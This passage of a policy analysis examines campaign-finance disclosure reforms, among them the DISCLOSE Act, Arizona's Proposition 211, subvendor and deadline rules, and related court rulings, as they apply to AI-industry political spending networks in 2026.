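Researchers have a way to ask legislators who gave up without making them confess. In a list experiment, half of a sample of legislators would see four ordinary reasons for not sponsoring an AI bill, such as lack of time or expertise, and would say only how many applied to them. The other half would see the same four plus "I was worried that an outside group would run ads against me." Nobody reveals which reasons applied, but the averages do:

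share deterred = average with the fifth reason − average without it

If the averages were 2.0 and 1.8, about 20 percent of legislators would have been deterred. The method needs many answers to be precise. With 300 legislators in each half, and answers that typically vary by about one reason per person, the margin of error would be 16 percentage points, so the true share could be from 4 to 36 percent. Such a survey is possible because there are more than 7,000 state legislators, but getting 600 of them to answer would be hard.

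## Disclosure reforms and the evidence for them

Most proposals on indirect political spending would require more disclosure, because courts accept disclosure rules far more readily than limits. Several states already require much of what reformers want from Congress. Under similar rules, voters would have learned much more about who paid for both AI networks' ads in 2026. They would have learned less about the nonprofits' messages on AI policy, because most of the state rules cover only messages about candidates or ballot measures.

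| Gap | Reform | Where it exists or has support | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofits don't name donors | Trace money to its original source | Arizona; Alaska's 2020 measure; the DISCLOSE Act in Congress | Donors who forbid election use of their money |
| Committees pay through intermediary firms | Report subvendors | California | Who owns the intermediary |
| Donors' names appear after the vote | Report large gifts within a day or two | California; the DISCLOSE Act | Gifts that arrive in the final hours |
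| Ads carry uninformative names | Name the largest donors in the ad | California, San Francisco and Arizona; the DISCLOSE Act | Smaller donors, and sometimes the original source |
| Influencers don't name who paid them | Label paid posts | California; the DISCLOSE Act | Who paid for posts that mention no candidate or ballot measure |
| Companies can give to nonprofits in private | Report political spending to shareholders | Voluntary in the US; mandatory in Britain | Executives' personal gifts |

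### Following money through a nonprofit

Public First Action gave its network's super PACs $24.3 million by September 30 and has not named the donors behind that money. The DISCLOSE Act would have required it to name them. Democrats have introduced versions of the bill since 2010. The 2026 text (Senator Whitehouse's office, 2026) covers companies, unions, super PACs and 501(c)(4) nonprofits. A group that spent more than $10,000 on elections in a two-year cycle would have 24 hours to report the spending and name everyone who had given it $10,000 or more during the cycle.

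The bill defines election spending broadly. It includes television and online ads that promote or attack a candidate without asking for a vote. It also includes a transfer to another group if the giver discussed election spending with the recipient, or had reason to know that the recipient would spend at least $50,000 on elections within two years. Public First Action's transfers to its own super PACs would very likely count, since it knew what those groups were for.

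Under the DISCLOSE Act, donors could stay anonymous by forbidding a group in writing to use their gifts for elections, as long as the group kept the money in a separate account. Anthropic's gifts probably fit this exception, in which case Public First Action would not have to name Anthropic, but it would have to name whoever supplied the $24.3 million. A nonprofit that paid for all its election work from a special fund would have to name only the donors to that fund, according to Senator Whitehouse's office (*DISCLOSE Act of 2026*, 2026).

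Longer chains of donations are harder to trace. Suppose an investor gives $1 million to nonprofit A, which sends $600,000 to nonprofit B, which sends $500,000 to a super PAC. Under current rules, the super PAC lists B, and nobody has to list the investor. Under the DISCLOSE Act, B would have to list A, but A would have to list the investor only if it had reason to know that B would put money into elections. If A's directors could plausibly say that they were supporting B's general work, the investor would remain undisclosed.

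*Whitehouse, Pappas, and Colleagues Reintroduce Updated DISCLOSE Act* (2026), from Senator Whitehouse's office, lists all 47 senators who caucus with the Democrats and 139 House Democrats as sponsors of the bill, and no Republicans. Senate Republicans blocked earlier versions in 2012 and twice in 2022. The 2026 bill was still in committee in May, according to PolicySoup's *DISCLOSE Act of 2026* (2026), and will expire with the current Congress in January 2027. Democrats will still need some Republican votes in the Senate and President Trump's signature to pass a new version.

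### How Arizona traces the original source

Arizona voters approved Proposition 211, the Voters' Right to Know Act, in 2022 with 72 percent of the vote. Federal law governs money in congressional races, so the act does not apply to ads like those Think Big ran for Representative Greg Stanton of Arizona. But all the AI safety laws passed so far are state laws, and Meta set up its committees to spend on state elections.

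The Arizona Supreme Court's *Center for Arizona Policy v. Arizona Secretary of State* (2026) describes how the act works. It applies to a group that uses donations to spend more than $50,000 on media in statewide campaigns, or $25,000 in other campaigns, during an election cycle. Before using a donation for campaign media, the group must tell the donor that it might do so and wait 21 days, unless the donor agrees in writing sooner. If the donor objects, the group can't use the money for that purpose.

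The group must then report every original source of more than $5,000 and every intermediary that passed on more than $5,000. An original source is someone who gave personal money or business income rather than money from another donor. Groups must also keep records of sums above $2,500 for five years and show them on request to the Citizens Clean Elections Commission, which enforces the act.

In the earlier example, the final spender's report would name the investor, nonprofit A and nonprofit B, regardless of what A knew about B's plans. But under the act, a nonprofit that gives cash must identify the people behind the money only if the spender asks in writing, and nothing expressly requires the spender to ask. A spender could therefore avoid learning who those people are by not asking.

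Alaska's voters approved a different method in 2020. Their measure required anyone who gave more than $2,000 in a year to a group that spends independently on candidates to report the gift and its true source within 24 hours. The state can then check the donor's report against the recipient's.

Once a nonprofit has mixed its donors' money, nobody can tell whose dollars it spent, so a law that traces spending to donors needs an accounting rule. Suppose a nonprofit receives $6 million from Ann, then $3 million from Ben, then $1 million from Carla, and sends $1 million to a super PAC.

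| Rule | Ann | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split in proportion to gifts | $600,000 | $300,000 | $100,000 |
| Last in, first out | $0 | $0 | $1 million |
| Name every large donor | Named, $6 million | Named, $3 million | Named, $1 million |

California applies the last-in, first-out rule to nonprofits that spend on its elections. A nonprofit can manipulate that rule by accepting a gift, just before it makes a transfer, from someone who doesn't mind publicity. A proportional rule is harder to manipulate, but it can hide large donors. If a nonprofit spent 1 percent of its money on elections, a $100,000 donor's share of that spending would be $1,000, which is below most reporting thresholds. The DISCLOSE Act requires disclosure of every large donor who has not opted out, which avoids both problems but can link people to ads that their money didn't buy.

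Arizona's Citizens Clean Elections Commission requires donors to disclose the gifts behind a transfer only up to the amount they are passing on. Republican legislative leaders argued that the commission had no authority to make such rules, but a trial judge rejected that argument in February 2026. The ruling is included in the commission's *Notice of Public Meeting and Possible Executive Session* (2026). Capping the total does not determine which donors a nonprofit must name when it passes on money.

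### Vendors and deadlines

The DISCLOSE Act would do little about the two Delaware companies that received nearly all of Think Big's and American Mission's payments. It would require a group to list the name and address of anyone it pays more than $1,000 for election work, and Think Big could comply by listing only Lantern Production Consultants. California requires committees to also report payments of $500 or more that their consultants make to other firms on their behalf. Under a similar federal rule, Think Big would have had to list the television stations, pollsters and printers that Lantern paid.

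The FEC could probably require some of this disclosure itself. In 2013 it told committees to identify the final recipients of some indirect payments, such as credit card bills and staff reimbursements, but it did not extend this to subvendors. The main drawback of subvendor reporting would be more bookkeeping.

Shorter reporting deadlines would be the simplest reform. A candidate who receives $1,000 or more in the last 20 days before an election must report it within 48 hours, but a super PAC that receives $1 million on the same day can wait for its next regular report. If super PACs had to follow the same rule, the public would have learned about the $2.15 million from Anthropic employees by June 13, ten days before the Manhattan primary, instead of three weeks after it.

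The DISCLOSE Act would also have led to disclosure on the same date, because Public First would have had one day to name its large donors after transferring $2 million to its affiliate on June 12. The Act would also have required Building the Future to name its funders within a day of its first big ad purchase in South Carolina.

A 20-day reporting window would not have covered Dario Amodei's $1 million gift, which arrived 50 days before the Manhattan vote. A rule like California's would have covered it, because California requires gifts of $1,000 or more to be reported within 24 hours during the last 90 days of a campaign.

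### Names on ads and on paid posts

California requires outside committees to name in their ads up to three of their largest donors who gave at least $50,000. A rule that covers only a committee's immediate donors would reveal little about who funds the AI networks. Think Big's ads, for example, would have named Leading the Future. The DISCLOSE Act may have the same weakness, since the official summary on GovInfo describes the label it requires as naming the donors who gave the organization the most in the past year.

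San Francisco goes further, requiring a committee to name the largest donors behind any top donor that is itself a committee. Arizona's commission must require ads to name the top three donors of original money. For Leading the Future's affiliates, those would be Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and one of the Brockmans, who gave equal amounts. For Jobs and Democracy PAC, they might be people nobody has yet connected to the race.

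The new version of the DISCLOSE Act would also require disclosure and labels when a group pays influencers to promote or oppose a candidate. California has required labels on paid posts about candidates and ballot measures since 2024. Neither rule would cover Build American AI's influencer campaign, because its posts did not mention an election.

Lobbying law might reach further. New York and Washington State require reports from groups that pay for campaigns urging the public to press lawmakers about legislation. In 2007 the US Senate voted 55 to 43 to remove a similar federal rule from an ethics bill. Even that rule might not have covered a paid post in which a mother tells her followers that AI helps her stay organized and should be built in the US. Congress could require a label on any paid post about public policy, but that requirement would also apply to charities, unions and medical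 campaigns, and courts might well find it too broad.

### What shareholders could learn

A group of law professors petitioned the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 2011 to require listed companies to tell shareholders about their political spending. The petition drew more than a million comments, but since 2015 Congress has used spending laws to stop the SEC from finishing such a rule. Many large companies publish some of this information voluntarily. Britain requires listed and other public companies to get shareholder approval for political donations above a small amount.

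A shareholder rule would have revealed little about the two AI networks in 2026. Leading the Future's money came almost entirely from a private investment firm and a married couple, and Anthropic disclosed its first gift to Public First Action without any such rule.

The rule would matter most for Meta, which set aside about $65 million for state politics in two committees. Shareholders might object to spending that much, but Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's votes, so they could not stop it. Disclosure to investors would still help outsiders if Meta also had to list its gifts to nonprofits, which no federal filing now shows.

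### What the courts allow

The Supreme Court set the basic test for disclosure laws in *Buckley v. Valeo* in 1976. Under this test, called exacting scrutiny, the government must show a substantial relation between the disclosure requirement and a sufficiently important interest. The Court accepted that disclosure helps voters judge candidates, deters corruption and helps enforce contribution limits. It also said a group could win an exemption by showing a reasonable probability that its donors would face threats, harassment or reprisals.

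In *Citizens United*, eight of the nine justices upheld disclosure requirements, even as the majority struck down the ban on corporate spending. They rejected the argument that Congress may require disclosure only for ads that ask for a vote. This supports the DISCLOSE Act's coverage of ads like the hypothetical one thanking Senator Smith. The ruling gives less support for requiring disclosure of messages that name no candidate, although the Court also cited an older decision upholding disclosure by lobbyists.

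*Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* made the test for disclosure rules stricter in 2021. California had required charities to give the state the names of their largest donors, which it was supposed to keep private. A trial court found that the Foundation's supporters had faced threats and physical attacks and that the state had accidentally published confidential donor records, according to Midpage. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement six to three, holding that a disclosure rule must be narrowly tailored to its purpose, even if it need not be the least restrictive option. California had collected donor lists from tens of thousands of charities but seldom used them to investigate fraud.

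Since then, laws that let donors opt out have fared better in court than laws that don't. In 2023 the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit ruled for a Wyoming gun group because the state had required it to name donors whose gifts "relate to" an ad but gave it no clear way to tell them apart from its other donors. In 2025 the same court upheld New Mexico's law, citing its opt-out among the features that kept it narrow. The Ninth Circuit has refused to block Alaska's rules or San Francisco's donor labels. In *Americans for Prosperity v. Meyer*, a federal trial judge in Arizona dismissed a First Amendment challenge to that state's act, and the challengers appealed to the Ninth Circuit.

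The Arizona Supreme Court upheld Proposition 211 on its face on June 29, 2026, with three of seven justices dissenting in part. The plaintiffs, two conservative nonprofits and two anonymous donors, relied only on the state constitution, so the court wrote its own test. A challenger must first show a concrete burden, such as a credible risk of threats. The state must then show that the disclosure rule meaningfully furthers election integrity or transparency and doesn't unreasonably burden speech.

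Much of the argument concerned donors whose money reaches a campaign group through intermediaries. The plaintiffs imagined someone who gives to a church, which passes the money to a group that buys campaign ads. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *AFP Foundation v. Meyer* makes the same complaint, that the law could require groups to name people who knew nothing of the ads they supposedly supported. The court read the act narrowly and held that the state can't require a group to name a donor who never had a chance to opt out, however many intermediaries the money passed through.

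That reading protects the churchgoer, but it may also weaken the law. The act does not specify who must notify donors further up the chain, and the court left that question to the commission or to later cases. If nobody has to notify them, an organizer could keep a large donor's name secret by adding an intermediary that never sends a notice. The commission could prevent this with a rule that money cannot pay for campaign ads until every large donor behind it has received a notice.

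The plaintiffs also won the right to argue that the act is unconstitutional as applied to them. The Goldwater Institute, the conservative legal group that represents them, called the decision a landmark for that reason in *Arizona Supreme Court Allows Donor Privacy Challenge to Proceed* (2026).

The February ruling, in a separate case, struck down a provision that barred the legislature from limiting the commission's rules, but left the rest of the act in force. The case is on appeal. The legislature still can't easily weaken the act, because Arizona requires a three-quarters vote in each chamber to amend a law that voters passed, and any amendment must further the law's purpose.

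### What donors do when the rules change

*In the Shadows of Sunlight* (Wood and Spencer, 2016) tests the prediction by opponents of disclosure that it will scare people out of politics. The study examines individual gifts to state candidates between 2000 and 2008, when some states made donors' names much easier to find. It estimates that, on average, fewer than one donor per candidate was likely to stop giving. People who gave small sums or held unusual political views did not react more strongly than others.

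La Raja (2014), in *Political Participation and Civic Courage*, found a larger effect in a survey experiment. People who learned that their names would become public were less willing to make small donations, or offered less, especially if they lived among people with different politics. Answers about hypothetical gifts probably overstate what people do, but the experiment can detect non-donors, who are missing from Wood and Spencer's records.

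Neither result is strong evidence about how someone giving $1 million to a nonprofit would behave. A donor who chose a nonprofit for its secrecy presumably cares more about privacy than a person who gave $250 to a state senator. Donors to the AI networks seem to vary a lot in how much they value privacy. Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans gave $75 million through a super PAC that had to name them, while Public First's donors mostly used the nonprofit. A tracing law might have led some of them to give less, give openly, or restrict their gifts to work outside elections.

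The best evidence that donors and groups reroute money when disclosure rules change comes from a 2018 court ruling. A federal judge struck down an FEC regulation that had let nonprofits name only the donors who paid for a particular ad, and nonprofits then had to name more of the people who gave for election spending. During the 2020 campaign, OpenSecrets found that nonprofits were reporting less election spending of their own and giving record sums to super PACs, which had to list only the nonprofit as the donor. Public First Action's $24.3 million took the same route six years later. The timing does not prove that the ruling caused the 2020 shift, since super PACs were growing anyway.

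National totals are consistent with donors moving from disclosed to undisclosed routes, but do not prove it. According to Senator Whitehouse's office, undisclosed money in federal elections rose from less than $5 million in 2006 to more than $300 million in 2012 and $1.9 billion in 2024. Total election spending also grew over those years, so undisclosed money could have risen without such a shift.

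Tracing laws try to stop people from avoiding disclosure by passing money through another group, so the main test is how often they reveal donors whom the old rules would have missed. Arizona's act has covered only two regular statewide elections, in 2024 and 2026, so there is little evidence yet. A researcher could list the original sources named by groups that reported under the act and count how many appeared nowhere in the state's ordinary filings. She would also need to check whether nonprofits that were active in 2022 stopped buying ads, because the count would miss groups that the law drove away.

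In 2012 an Arizona nonprofit gave $11 million to a California committee involved in two ballot measure campaigns. State officials sued, and on the day before the election the group admitted that the money had come from a second nonprofit through a third. Voters learned that the donor was a front, but not whose money it was. The following year the groups agreed to pay a $1 million penalty. A law requiring disclosure of the original donors might have revealed their names, but only if someone had enforced it before the vote.

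### Who would enforce the rules

The FEC, which would enforce the DISCLOSE Act, needs four votes to impose a penalty and has lacked a quorum since April 2025. In February 2026, Trump chose two Republican lawyers, Andrew Woodson and Ashley Stow, as the nominees whose confirmation would restore the quorum. Greenwood (2026), in *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*, reported that the Senate Rules Committee advanced them on a party-line vote on December 1. Greenwood expected the full Senate, where Republicans held 53 seats, to confirm them on December 7. Issue One welcomed the restored quorum in its statement *Federal Election Commission Back in Business After 19 Months*, but it issued the statement before the confirmation vote.

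Even with Woodson and Stow, the commission would have only four members, two from each party, so every penalty would need a unanimous vote. That would be hard to get on the complaint about Think Big's and American Mission's payments, since three commissioners voted to dismiss a similar complaint in 2022. The agency also estimated in its financial report that the staff who left in fiscal year 2026 had more than 300 years of combined federal service.

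If the FEC fails to act on a complaint within 120 days, the complainant can sue the agency. If the agency then does not comply with a court order within 30 days, the complainant can sue the alleged violator directly. Campaign Legal Center filed its complaint in May, so it could have sued from early September. But a lawsuit takes years, and the five-year limit on civil penalties keeps running meanwhile.

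Arizona's system is stronger on paper. The Citizens Clean Elections Commission can issue subpoenas, investigate and impose fines on its own, and voters can sue to make it act. The penalty for hiding a contribution is one to three times the amount hidden, so a company that hid a $300,000 contribution would face a fine of $300,000 to $900,000. The FEC fined the Hamilton Company $56,000 for an illegal contribution of the same size. The offenses differ, but a company has much less reason to obey the law when the fine is only about a fifth of what it gave.

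### Retaliation, inattention and threats

Donors sometimes face danger. At the Arizona Supreme Court, lawyers for the nonprofits cited the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk as evidence of a "retaliatory environment," according to the Arizona Capitol Times. Proposition 211 keeps a donor's name private if disclosure would probably create a serious risk of physical harm to the donor or the donor's family. The DISCLOSE Act would exempt people who provide specific evidence of serious threats, harassment or reprisals, but criticism and social ostracism wouldn't count.

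Arizona's exemption does not seem to cover losing a job, which may be the more realistic worry in the AI industry. An engineer at a company whose president funds Leading the Future might hesitate to give $20,000 to a group that wants stricter rules if her manager could read about it. The people most able to warn about dangerous AI systems may have the most to lose from disclosure. Higher thresholds would help such donors while keeping little information from the public. With a threshold of $100,000, voters would still learn who supplied almost all of Leading the Future's money. The same threshold would also have covered most of the money that Anthropic's staff gave to Public First.

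Few people read campaign filings, but voters can use the information in them secondhand. Lupia (1994), in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, surveyed Californians who had just voted on five complicated insurance measures. Voters who knew little about the measures but knew where the insurance industry stood voted much like well-informed voters. Wood (2021), in *Learning from Campaign Finance Information*, found in survey experiments that people thought worse of candidates supported by undisclosed money. Both results depend on voters hearing the information, and in 2026 they mostly heard it from opponents and reporters, who need time to find it. That is one reason disclosure deadlines may matter more than the number of donors a law requires groups to disclose.

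A donor's name also has to mean something to voters. "The insurance industry" was a useful cue in an election about insurance, but "Marc Andreessen" is useful only to people who know what he wants, and a legal label would not explain that. The names behind Public First Action would have the same problem. Voters might learn more from a short description of each donor's business, although campaigns would fight over the wording.

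Disclosure is weakest against threats. A legislator who worries about attack ads already knows that Leading the Future opposes strict AI rules, so a better label on the ad tells her nothing new. It could help her only by making the ad less effective. In the earlier model of a safety bill, an attack cost a legislator 4 points, and a bill needed 20 backers before it was safe to support. If naming the donors cut the damage to 3 points, the threshold would fall to

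5 × 3 / 1 = 15 backers

That effect would help and is plausible, since naming donors removed an unknown group's advantage in experiments. But disclosure might also make the threat more convincing, because a public list of billionaire donors would make Leading the Future's claims about its wealth easier to believe.

Limits on spending would address the threat directly, but the courts have blocked nearly all of them. Arizona's constitution still forbids corporations from giving money to influence elections, but the state's highest court noted that the ban probably violates the First Amendment. The US Supreme Court struck down Montana's ban on independent corporate spending in 2012. Reversing those rulings would take either a new decision by the Court or a constitutional amendment, which needs two-thirds of both chambers of Congress and the approval of 38 states. A ban on corporate spending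 would also have missed most of Leading the Future's money, which the law treats as coming from individuals, but a cap on gifts to super PACs would have covered it. Maine voters approved a cap of $5,000 a year in 2024, and a federal judge blocked it in 2025. Under a national version, Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans could have given Leading the Future a combined $20,000 a year instead of $75 million.
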